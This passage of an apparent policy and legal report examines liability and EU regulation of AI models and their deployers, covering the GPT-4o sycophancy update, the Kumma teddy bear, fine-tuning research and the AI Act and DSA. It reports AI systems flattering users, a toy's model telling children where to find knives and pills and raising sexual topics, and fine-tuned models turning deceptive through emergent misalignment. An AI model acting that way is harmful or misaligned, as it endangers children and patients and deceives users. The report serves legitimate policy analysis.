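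Businesses that relied on ChatGPT could hardly have anticipated this. OpenAI expected the update's effect to be subtle, so it did not announce it, and later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. Businesses that built their own products on GPT-4o through the API may not have received the update. OpenAI described the change only as an update to ChatGPT, and *2nd May 2025*, a blog post about the incident (Willison, 2025), refers to a custom version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used. The episode is therefore good evidence of how a developer can miss a fault, but not of harm in other companies' products.

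Suppose Tarn made the same mistake with the model it rents to the pharmacy chain. The pharmacy could run a set of test conversations every morning, such as one with a patient who wants to stop taking a heart drug. If it noticed the flattery, it could add an instruction to its assistant's system prompt, or go back to an older version of the model if Tarn still offered one. But the pharmacy and every other customer would first have to think of testing for flattery. Tarn could prevent the problem with the least effort, by running one test before releasing the update.

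*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) compares such faults to common-mode failure in engineering, in which backup systems fail together because they share a defect. A flaw in one model simultaneously reaches every product that uses it, unless something downstream catches it.

Some inherited faults are harder for developers to remove. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers know little about how training choices affect fairness in later uses, so careful selection of the training data does not guarantee a fair product. They recommend that developers study that link and disclose whom they supply, and that businesses using a model test it in their own setting. Their argument weakens the claim made by campaigners during the drafting of the AI Act that a developer can correct a bias once for everybody.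 It matters less for the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI could restore the old version without fully understanding the fault.

### A poor fit: the teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. In November 2025 it used GPT-4o unless its owner chose another model. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the yearly toy-safety report of the American consumer group PIRG, found that the bear would tell a child where to look for knives, pills and matches. In conversations of up to an hour, it also discussed sexual topics in detail and introduced some that the researchers had not mentioned. When running on a model from Mistral, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, so changing suppliers would not have been enough to make it safe.

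Much of this came from a mismatch between the model and its use. An answer about where people keep their knives is harmless to an adult, and OpenAI told PIRG that it did not allow anyone under 13 to use its models. But part of the problem probably came from the model itself. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which is where Kumma became most explicit.

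PIRG also tested two other talking toys, Miko 3 and a stuffed rocket from Curio. Both mostly changed the subject or told the child to ask a grown-up. Curio's privacy terms list OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data, so its rocket may well have used an OpenAI model too. This suggests that a toymaker can do a lot to make a general model suitable for children. The evidence is limited because PIRG fully tested only three toys and could not establish which models two of them used.

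When PIRG asked OpenAI about companies that put its models in toys, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require businesses to keep minors safe. After the report came out, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys. Reports differ on what happened next. AFP found that FoloToy's website listed its teddy bear as running on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, while Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that OpenAI had apparently restored FoloToy's access. A developer can quickly cut off a careless customer but can't stop it from moving its product to another developer's model.

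A year later, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy had evidently made the toy safer, whether by adding filters or by changing the model. Two other toys in PIRG's 2026 tests gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

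FoloToy knew it was selling a teddy bear, and an hour of conversation with the toy would have exposed the problem. But OpenAI could at least have asked what FoloToy was building. PIRG later tried signing up as a developer with five AI companies. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, and that only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

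Asking customers a question on a form costs a developer almost nothing, but they can lie. Checking their answers against how they use the model costs more. OpenAI told PIRG that it already monitored activity for violations of its policies, yet it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG's tests. Both companies could have taken inexpensive precautions, so a rule that held only the one able to prevent the harm most cheaply liable would excuse the other for doing nothing. It would be better to let an injured child's family sue both companies and leave them to argue over how much of the damages each should pay.

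### A fault introduced by fine-tuning

Businesses can also create a fault without meaning to. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

A control experiment used the same faulty code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for teaching. This removed most of the effect, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The cause therefore seemed to be the apparent intention behind the code rather than its flaws. The same paper describes a later experiment by Dickson (2025), which found that even the teaching version made models somewhat worse than they were before fine-tuning.

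*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. Misalignment rose on all six tests, including by 23.1 percentage points on deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods) and 13.4 on a general test of alignment. But of twelve open models given similar training, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, showed the effect consistently. Dickson found misalignment rates well under 1 per cent in the open models he tested, though still about ten times the rates before fine-tuning.

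The effect is therefore real but inconsistent. A software firm that fine-tuned a small open model on its own old code would probably avoid the effect. A firm that fine-tuned GPT-4o might not, and it would have little reason to check, because it would be testing whether the model wrote better code, not whether it had started to deceive people about other things. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that the models that behaved best before fine-tuning tended to deteriorate most, though this may only mean that they were more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. If the pattern holds, a developer's good test results are a poor guide to how a model will behave after a customer has fine-tuned it.

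Fine-tuning of this kind is far below the one-third threshold above which the Commission treats a business as the provider of a model it has changed. The estimate again uses the formula computing ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size or the amount of its training data. The size doesn't affect the comparison, because fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters. The computing used for fine-tuning, as a fraction of that used for the original training, is therefore the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of original training tokens. We can assume that the fine-tuning used 6,000 coding examples of 500 tokens each, roughly the scale of these experiments, and use Tarn's 500-billion-parameter model as a stand-in for GPT-4o.

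| | Tokens | Computing (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 10 trillion | 3×10<sup>25</sup> |
| Fine-tuning on faulty code | 3 million | 9×10<sup>18</sup> |
| Threshold if the business knows the original figure | | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Threshold if it does not | | About 3.3×10<sup>24</sup> |

The fine-tuning used about 0.00003 per cent of the computing used to train the original model. The business would have to use about a million times as much to become a provider, or about 370,000 times as much if it did not know Tarn's figure. Even if the assumptions about tokens were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the business would not be a provider.

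A business could therefore make a model much more deceptive without taking on any of the AI Act's duties for model providers. Tarn would still have those duties for the model it trained, but it is unclear how much it would have to test a version that a customer had altered. The altered model could reach the public without anyone having a clear duty to test it as a model. The business would still be the provider of the system it sold, but a coding assistant would probably not count as high-risk. An injured user might have a claim against the business.

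A better rule than a computing threshold would require someone to repeat the developer's safety tests after fine-tuning and deal with any serious decline. Who can do this most easily depends on where the training happened. If the firm fine-tuned the model through Tarn's interface, Tarn already has the tests and the altered weights, and could run the tests before switching the new version on. If the firm downloaded the weights, Tarn may not know that the altered model exists, so the firm has to run the tests, perhaps using ones Tarn has published.

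### What developers' contracts ask of customers

Developers use their contracts to assign many of these duties to customers. OpenAI's usage policies made FoloToy responsible for protecting children from unsuitable content. OpenAI also gives businesses tools for detecting harmful content, though PIRG could not tell whether businesses had to use them. Even optional tools and safety guides can shift responsibility, because a developer can later argue that a customer who ignored them was careless.

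Google's written rules are stricter than OpenAI's. According to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, Google forbids businesses to use its Gemini interface in products for under-18s, but Miko robots and BubblePal stuffed animals use it. OpenAI forbids only products that exploit, endanger or sexualise minors. An unenforced ban protects few children, though it may help the developer in court. R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, complained that AI companies "leave it up to unvetted third parties to make it safe".

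Daily Voice reported that campaigners found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site in November 2026. Many of the listings promoted the toys for children as young as three but gave their age range as 16 to 18. One plush bunny for ages three and up could connect to ChatGPT, whose terms set a minimum age of 13.

Developers can also ask customers for an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost of claims. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), the lawyer Lena Kempe advises AI companies to forbid customers from modifying a model or using it in risky fields such as mental health, employment and finance. She also suggests requiring customers to report uses outside the agreement and to pay for any lawsuits that result from modifications or risky uses.

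Her version is fairly reasonable because it makes customers pay for choices they made, but a broader indemnity would not be. If Tarn's update made the pharmacy's assistant flatter patients, and the pharmacy had agreed to cover every claim, the cost would fall on the company that could do least about the fault. A customer might sign such a contract anyway because, as Cobbe and colleagues explain, a large developer hardly depends on any one customer, while the customer may depend heavily on the developer. The developer can therefore set the terms. Many developers reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will and disclaim responsibility for what happens when people use it.

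The same imbalance affects how developers classify themselves under European data protection law. A "controller" decides why and how to use personal data and carries most of the duties, while a "processor" only acts on a controller's instructions. Cobbe and colleagues found that AI companies typically call themselves processors in their contracts, even where they use customers' data to improve their own services. The Court of Justice has consistently decided this question on the facts rather than the contract, as the UK Supreme Court did with the status of Uber's drivers. But a court can only rule if someone brings a case, and a small business may not want to sue a supplier it relies on.

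An indemnity is also worth only as much as the customer can pay. If a toymaker went bankrupt after a child was hurt, OpenAI might still face the family's claim and be unable to recover the money from the toymaker. That gives developers some reason to care who their customers are, if courts allow such claims against developers.

### Google as a component maker

The *Garcia* lawsuit over Character.AI tested this, because Megan Garcia sued Google as well as the company that made the app. American law generally holds a component maker liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and the integration made that product defective.

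Google replied that Garcia had not identified any Google component in the app, or shown that Google took a substantial part in putting one there. According to Edwards and colleagues, Judge Conway relied on Garcia's allegations that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and had provided infrastructure the app could not run without. She reasoned that if these allegations were true, Google had "substantially participated in integrating its models into Character A.I."

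Conway also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing, which required showing that Google gave substantial assistance. Google had supplied cloud computing with specialised AI chips that Character.AI needed to operate. Kempe, writing in Bloomberg Government, describes this as more than a generic business service. She warns that cloud companies, chip suppliers and model developers could all face similar claims.

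One early ruling in a case that settled may not support that conclusion. On Garcia's account, Google was much closer to Character.AI than a developer is to the thousands of businesses that buy standard access to its model. Nothing suggests, for example, that OpenAI helped to design Kumma. A family suing OpenAI over the bear would probably have to show that GPT-4o was defective, perhaps because its safeguards weakened in long conversations. A fault like the April 2025 flattery would make an easier case, since it was in the model before any customer used it.

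Aiding and abetting also normally requires knowledge of the other party's wrongdoing, which gives developers a reason not to ask what their customers are building. A negligence rule could correct this by treating a failure to ask as careless when the answer would have been easy to get.

### Should the developer pay first?

Some scholars argue for strict liability or enterprise liability because it is difficult to trace a fault through several companies. Enterprise liability roughly means that a business pays for the harm its activities cause. A review on the legal site Jotwell of Cobbe and colleagues' paper mentions both. If the developer had to compensate an injured person first, it could then recover the money from a customer that was at fault. The companies, which hold the records, would have to trace the fault themselves.

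This would help most when the company that sold the product is abroad, bankrupt or impossible to find, as the seller of Heather Oberdorf's dog collar was. It would also give developers a reason to screen their customers and to test for faults that every product inherits. But developers would raise their prices or turn away whole industries. They might refuse the pharmacy chain along with the careless toymaker, and patients would lose an assistant that could have helped them.

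The objection is most serious for open models, because their developers can't screen customers or withdraw a faulty version from other people's computers. The fine-tuning experiments strengthen Fei-Fei Li's warning that liability would make companies stop releasing such models. Someone can make a sound model deceptive with a tiny fraction of the computing used to build it, and the developer may never find out. Customers would also lose some protection if open models disappeared, because a downloaded model doesn't change overnight the way GPT-4o did in ChatGPT.

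However, this is a reason to spare open developers from paying for other people's changes, not for faults already in the model at release. Open weights also make it easier to tell original faults from later changes. An injured person's expert can put the same questions to the original and altered models and see whether both give the harmful answer. With a closed model, only the developer may be able to run that test, particularly after it has withdrawn the version involved.

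A workable rule would make any commercial developer liable for faults it could reasonably have found before release, and make whoever altered the model liable for faults the alteration added. Universities and volunteers that publish models outside commercial activity could reasonably be exempt, as they are under the EU's new product directive. Emergent misalignment would still be a hard case, because the harm comes partly from the customer's data and partly from how the original model responds to them, and only two of the twelve open models responded badly. Until developers can predict which models will do so, the business that fine-tunes a model and sells the result is usually best placed to test it before it causes harm.

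## 2026: Whether a provider can disclaim high-risk uses

OpenAI's and Google's usage rules did little to make AI toys safe for children. Under the EU AI Act, a written ban on certain uses may also affect the developer's legal category. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the use its provider intends, so a chatbot's developer could avoid the Act's heaviest duties for AI systems by forbidding customers to use the chatbot to screen job applicants. In May 2026 the Commission proposed limits on how far such a ban can reduce a developer's duties.

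### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6*, the official copy of the classification rules, sets out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first covers AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, if an outside body must check the product's safety. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The second covers the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, which span eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. In recruitment, these uses include filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

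The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, make human oversight possible, and show that it is accurate and secure. The provider must demonstrate all this in a conformity assessment before the system goes on sale.

The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside that purpose that the provider could have predicted. The provider of a high-risk system must plan for such misuse, but misuse alone does not make a system high-risk. If the fictional Tarn does not intend Tarn Chat for recruitment, a recruiter who uses it to rank applicants is misusing it, and Tarn has no high-risk duties. Tarn therefore has a strong reason to keep recruitment out of Tarn Chat's stated purpose.

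The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a July 2026 amendment, gave the provider's stated purpose more weight in deciding what counts as a safety component. A component has a safety function only if its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. But a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. So a lift maker could not avoid the category by advertising its door software as a way to shorten waiting times if a fault could crush someone.

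### The self-assessment in Article 6(3)

A provider can accept that its system serves a use in Annex III and still conclude that the system is not high-risk, because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which might look like this in recruitment:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning CVs into a table.
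- It improves the result of work a person has already completed, such as the wording of a recruiter's finished report.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it. It might point out that a recruiter marked one applicant unusually harshly.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by sorting applications by vacancy before a recruiter reads them.

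Law firms report similar examples from the Commission's draft guidelines. Freshfields mentions turning unstructured data into structured data, and ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* mentions classifying documents.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. In EU data protection law, profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of their personal data, for example to predict their performance at work. Software that ranks applicants by suitability does this, so its provider cannot claim the exemption even if a recruiter makes the final decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that a provider cannot escape the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Workday's argument that employers keep full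 control of hiring would therefore give a provider in Europe little help in avoiding that category.

A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on sale, register the system in an EU database and give national authorities the assessment on request. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) adds that authorities can correct a wrong classification.

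These duties apply only to providers that accept their system has a use listed in Annex III. A developer that says its chatbot is not meant for recruitment has no exemption to document or register. A disclaimer therefore leaves regulators with less to check than a claim that a recruitment tool is harmless.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, address such disclaimers. Paragraph 11 asks providers to describe a system's functions and intended uses without ambiguity. Paragraph 12 applies this to general-purpose systems and has two main rules:

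- **Breadth:** If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. This applies particularly where the system's abilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.
- **Contradiction:** An exclusion in the terms of service is "insufficient" if the provider's examples, product positioning or overall presentation promote the excluded use.

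Under paragraph 13, the provider makes the initial assessment and national authorities supervise it. Paragraph 14 warns customers that they can become providers.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads paragraph 12 as creating a presumption that a broadly marketed system is high-risk, and expects that presumption to be hard to rebut. The firm notes that many developers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

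The contradiction rule is easy to defend because the Act's definition of intended purpose includes sales materials, and nothing in it gives a contract priority over an advertisement.

The breadth rule has a weaker legal basis. The Act defines purpose by what the provider specifies, and it is unclear whether a provider that never mentions recruitment has specified it. The Commission also relies on foreseeability, but the Act uses that concept to define misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose. Developers could add that the Council's 2022 draft expressly treated possible high-risk uses as intended unless the developer excluded them, and that lawmakers left this rule out of the final Act.

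The Commission could reply that a developer that advertises a chatbot for "any office task" has specified recruitment, because recruitment is an office task. That is convincing for sweeping advertisements but less so for a developer that calls its product a general assistant. A better, more practical argument for the rule is that without it, developers with the vaguest marketing would have the lightest duties.

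Microsoft objected in 2022 that nobody can meet the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose, and that objection still applies. Most developers would probably respond by excluding high-risk uses in every document, which would at least warn customers clearly.

Like the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, these guidelines will not be binding even when final. The Act required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but even the draft was more than three months late. Consultation on the draft ended on 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December.

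### A chatbot that forbids what its sales page shows

Suppose Tarn's terms forbid customers to screen job applicants with Tarn Chat, but its sales page shows a recruiter uploading forty CVs and the chatbot picking the best five. Under the draft, Tarn Chat is high-risk because the page promotes a use in Annex III. Tarn cannot claim the exemption either, because picking the best applicants involves profiling. Even without the guidelines, Tarn would probably lose an argument that its terms keep Tarn Chat out of the high-risk category, since the page is evidence of the intended purpose.

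The first four rows of the table each change one thing about this example. The last adds a fact to the fourth.

| What changes | Likely result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The page shows the recruiter approving the chatbot's choices. | High-risk | Human approval does not change the purpose, and the chatbot still profiles people. |
| The page shows the chatbot only copying degrees and dates into a spreadsheet. | Perhaps exempt, if Tarn documents and registers its assessment | Copying is a narrow procedural task. Tarn would still have to rule out ranking clearly, because the same chatbot can do it. |
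| The page drops the recruiter and offers help with "any office task". | Probably high-risk under the draft, but doubtful under the Act alone | The terms exclude screening, but the page suggests no limit. |
| The page replaces the recruiter with a ban on screening, which the instructions and technical documents repeat. | Probably not high-risk | The limit is clear and consistent. |
| Tarn repeats the ban everywhere, but learns that thousands of recruiters ignore it. | Probably still not high-risk | Intended purpose depends on what the provider tells people, not on what customers do. |

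The last result is the most troubling. The Council's 2022 draft set conditions on expected and actual misuse, but paragraph 12 of the new draft has no equivalent for a developer whose documents are all consistent. A national authority could argue that Tarn is not serious about its ban if Tarn keeps selling subscriptions to recruitment agencies, but the new draft gives that argument little support.

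The final text could deny an exclusion's protection to a developer that knows customers widely ignore the exclusion and does nothing. A developer could keep the protection if it monitored use and acted on what it found, much as OpenAI proposed in 2022.

American law on medical devices uses a broader idea of intent. Software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, although Congress has excluded some wellness and clinical-support software. Under its regulation on intended uses, the Food and Drug Administration can infer "objective intent" from advertising, a device's design, the circumstances of its sale or the maker's knowledge of how people use it. Since 2021 the regulation has made clear that a maker's knowledge that doctors use an authorised device for an unapproved purpose is not enough by itself to show intent. Tarn could not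 rely on that protection if patients were adjusting their heart drugs on Tarn Chat's advice, because no regulator has authorised the chatbot as a device. The agency could therefore treat Tarn's knowledge as evidence of intent, whereas the EU definition lists only information that the provider supplies.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider in three situations:

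- **Rebranding:** The customer puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- **Substantial modification:** The customer changes a high-risk system in a way the original conformity assessment did not foresee. The change must affect the system's compliance or its intended purpose, and the system must remain high-risk.
- **New purpose:** The customer gives a system that was not high-risk a purpose that makes it so.

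Schnurr illustrates substantial modification with a retailer that buys software for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department later uses the software to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a tool that analyses video recordings. Together these changes probably make the retailer the provider. Lowering the shortlist cut-off, or retraining the software on the past year's applications, is a less clear case. Schnurr points out that the original provider can influence what counts as substantial by choosing how many future changes its conformity assessment covers.

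A company can give a system a new purpose without changing it technically. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company sends CVs and a prewritten prompt to a general-purpose system through its interface and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment tool, although it has done no training and so is far below the one-third threshold for becoming the provider of a model.

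It is less clear what happens when staff use a general office assistant to summarise and compare CVs but do the ranking themselves. Schnurr warns that a strict reading would turn many ordinary employers into providers. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from several companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, and such companies benefit from a narrow high-risk category. The concern is still reasonable, because an employer whose staff occasionally paste CVs into a chatbot is poorly equipped to carry out a conformity assessment.

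When a customer becomes the provider of a system, the original provider loses that role but must help the new provider. Since July 2026 this help has expressly included technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Information about failure modes matters most for alignment failures. If Tarn knew that its model favoured applicants who praised themselves, a recruitment firm would need to know this before selling a ranking tool built on Tarn Chat.

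However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a checklist for recruitment systems built on another company's model. Their paper, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, shows that the company building such a system is responsible for its compliance but may be unable to get the technical information it needs to prove that compliance.

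### How Article 25 conflicts with the draft guidelines

Paragraph 12 gives developers a reason to exclude high-risk uses in every document. If Tarn does so, it avoids the high-risk category and can also refuse to help a recruitment firm that builds on Tarn Chat anyway. If the Commission becomes stricter about vague marketing, more customers may lose their right to that help.

Developers can also cite Article 25 against the breadth rule. It expressly mentions general-purpose systems that are not high-risk until a customer changes their purpose, so lawmakers evidently expected some to start outside the category. If broad marketing were enough to make a system high-risk, this provision would apply mainly to systems whose providers had carefully excluded high-risk uses. That reading is possible but surprisingly narrow.

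The two texts may also require different degrees of clarity. Under Article 25, Tarn's ban could count as "clearly specified" in its terms even though the sales page contradicts it. But this probably would not help Tarn. Its advertising had already made Tarn Chat high-risk, so the customer did not turn it into a high-risk system.

Even a consistent exclusion may not end Tarn's duties. A separate rule in Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The July amendments added AI models to the supplies it covers. The rule has no exception for suppliers that exclude high-risk uses, and Schnurr considers it unclear whether they still have to cooperate. The wording suggests they do, but that would leave the other exception with little effect. A supplier has the weakest case for refusing to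 cooperate if it sells to a recruitment firm knowing what the firm is building. If the firm hid its plans, it would be unfair to blame Tarn for the lack of an agreement.

Schnurr also asks where a provider must state its exclusion, and whether the provider must back it up with technical safeguards. In a footnote to the draft, the Commission promised separate guidelines on Article 25, which might answer these questions. It does not appear to have published them by early December 2026.

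### What changed in July 2026

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

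Providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption must still register, although the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that they now have to supply less information. The Act's transitional rule also exempts systems on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. A developer that regularly replaces the model behind its chatbot may not benefit from this rule for long.

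Since 2 December 2026, the same law has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, such as those that xAI's chatbot Grok had made. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits a provider from offering a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also prohibits offering a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if making such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.

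A disclaimer is therefore a much weaker defence against the ban than against high-risk classification. Suppose Tarn adds an image generator and forbids sexual images of real people, but users can repeatedly get such images by rewording their requests. Tarn breaks the ban unless it has adequate safeguards. The European Union lists usage restrictions among the possible safeguards, along with training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and images, and detecting abuse. But the measures must demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, and the provider must respond to reported misuse. A customer or other deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making this material.

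This test covers alignment failures that a test of intended purpose would not. Tarn may never have wanted its model to undress people, but it would still have to deal with that behaviour if it was foreseeable and users could reproduce it.

The same approach would be harder to apply to recruitment. Developers can try to block the banned images altogether, but ranking job applicants is lawful and can be useful, so the high-risk rules are meant to ensure that someone does it carefully. The Commission could still apply part of the approach to developers that rely on an exclusion. If Tarn says its chatbot is not for screening applicants, it could reasonably be required to make the chatbot decline when a user uploads forty CVs and asks for the best five.

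## August 2026: A chatbot classified as a search engine

The AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply before December 2027, but the Commission has already put ChatGPT under demanding duties through an older law, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. The DSA's top tier covers "very large" online platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to this tier as a search engine, a category that had included only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service in the tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

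### The user count

A search engine or platform qualifies as very large once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Search engines must publish their own counts at least every six months, so OpenAI supplied the number that led to its designation. In October 2025 it reported an average of 120.4 million users. That figure covered only ChatGPT's search feature (Jahangir, 2025, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*).

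The Commission took ten months to decide. By then OpenAI had reported 159.1 million users for the six months to March 2026, more than Bing's 119 million but well below Google's 364 million. The latest count, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million for the six months to September, more than four times the threshold.

OpenAI counts only people who use search. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, would count every user, because the model determines when to search the web. The choice of method made no difference to OpenAI, but it could to a smaller company. Suppose the fictional Tarn Chat has 60 million monthly users in the EU, and 40 million of them receive an answer based on a web search. Tarn would be below the threshold using OpenAI's method and above it if every user were counted.

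### Whether writing an answer counts as searching

The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that searches "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format", which clearly includes a chatbot's paragraph. The AI Act also supports the Commission here, because according to one of its recitals, a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer may be a search engine.

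ChatGPT does not search all websites, since it relies partly on other companies' search services and site owners can opt out. Critics could object that this disqualifies it as a search engine, but no search engine covers every website. Lorente and Gardhouse note that site owners can opt out of Google too, and that Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.

The word "intermediary" is harder to apply, because an intermediary normally deals in other people's material and ChatGPT writes its own. Tobias Mast, a media law researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), considers the classification reasonable but warns that some of the DSA's provisions fit chatbots imperfectly for this reason. The Commission's best reply is that an answer built from web pages, with links to them, still connects a reader with what other people published.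 A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* made a similar point, saying that ChatGPT "can redirect you to a website".

That reply does not work when ChatGPT answers from its training alone. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that even then it is much like a search engine, because the model's parameters store knowledge as an index does. Their argument stretches the definition too far, because a model without web access searches no websites, and they accept that nobody can trace the knowledge in its parameters to particular sources. The AI Act's recital likewise covers a chatbot only "to the extent that" it searches.

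OpenAI was in a poor position to dispute the label. In its own transparency reports, it had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties for search engines since 2024, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). After the decision, a spokesperson said the company was preparing to meet the extra requirements (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). Amazon and Zalando both challenged their designations in the EU courts, but OpenAI does not appear to have done so.

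### What OpenAI must do by January 2027

The European Commission gave OpenAI four months from notification, "by January 2027", to comply. The main duties are these:

- **Risk assessment:** OpenAI must examine how its service might spread illegal content or harm minors, people's mental and physical well-being, fundamental rights, elections or public security. It must do so again before it introduces a feature likely to affect these risks critically.
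- **Mitigation:** It must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.
- **Audit:** Independent auditors must check its compliance every year.
- **Access for researchers:** Approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks. Others, including researchers at non-profit groups, can use data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.
- **Advertising archive:** OpenAI must publish a searchable record of each advertisement, including who placed it, how they targeted it and how many people it reached. The record stays up for a year after the advertisement last runs.

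The archive matters because ChatGPT began showing advertisements to some European users in the same month, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, but fines can take years. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later for failing to assess the risks from illegal products.

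The risk assessment can cover alignment failures that other laws do not. If ChatGPT's answers flattered people into ignoring medical advice, OpenAI would have to consider the effect on their well-being, even though it never intended the flattery. Nobody would have to prove that a particular answer injured someone. But the duty covers effects across society, and harmed patients would not receive compensation through the assessment.

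### Search, chat or both

All of this depends on how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In a two-sentence explanation, the European Commission described ChatGPT as a system that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and therefore as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The Commission had not published the decision itself when Mast commented in early September.

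The difference could be large in practice. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of a local election. Asking ChatGPT for the candidates' names should fall under the DSA, but discussing whom to vote for may not, even though false claims could influence the voter more in that discussion. Members of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps (MLex).

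OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* already listed "ChatGPT Search" and "ChatGPT" as different services, along with a public catalogue of GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users have customised with their own instructions and files. The table shows how the DSA might apply to each.

| Part of ChatGPT | Likely position under the DSA | What remains uncertain |
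|---|---|---|
| Answers based on a web search | Covered by the designation | How the rules apply to text that the model writes |
| Conversation without a search | Perhaps covered by the risk assessment as a related system | Whether the Commission and the courts accept that reading |
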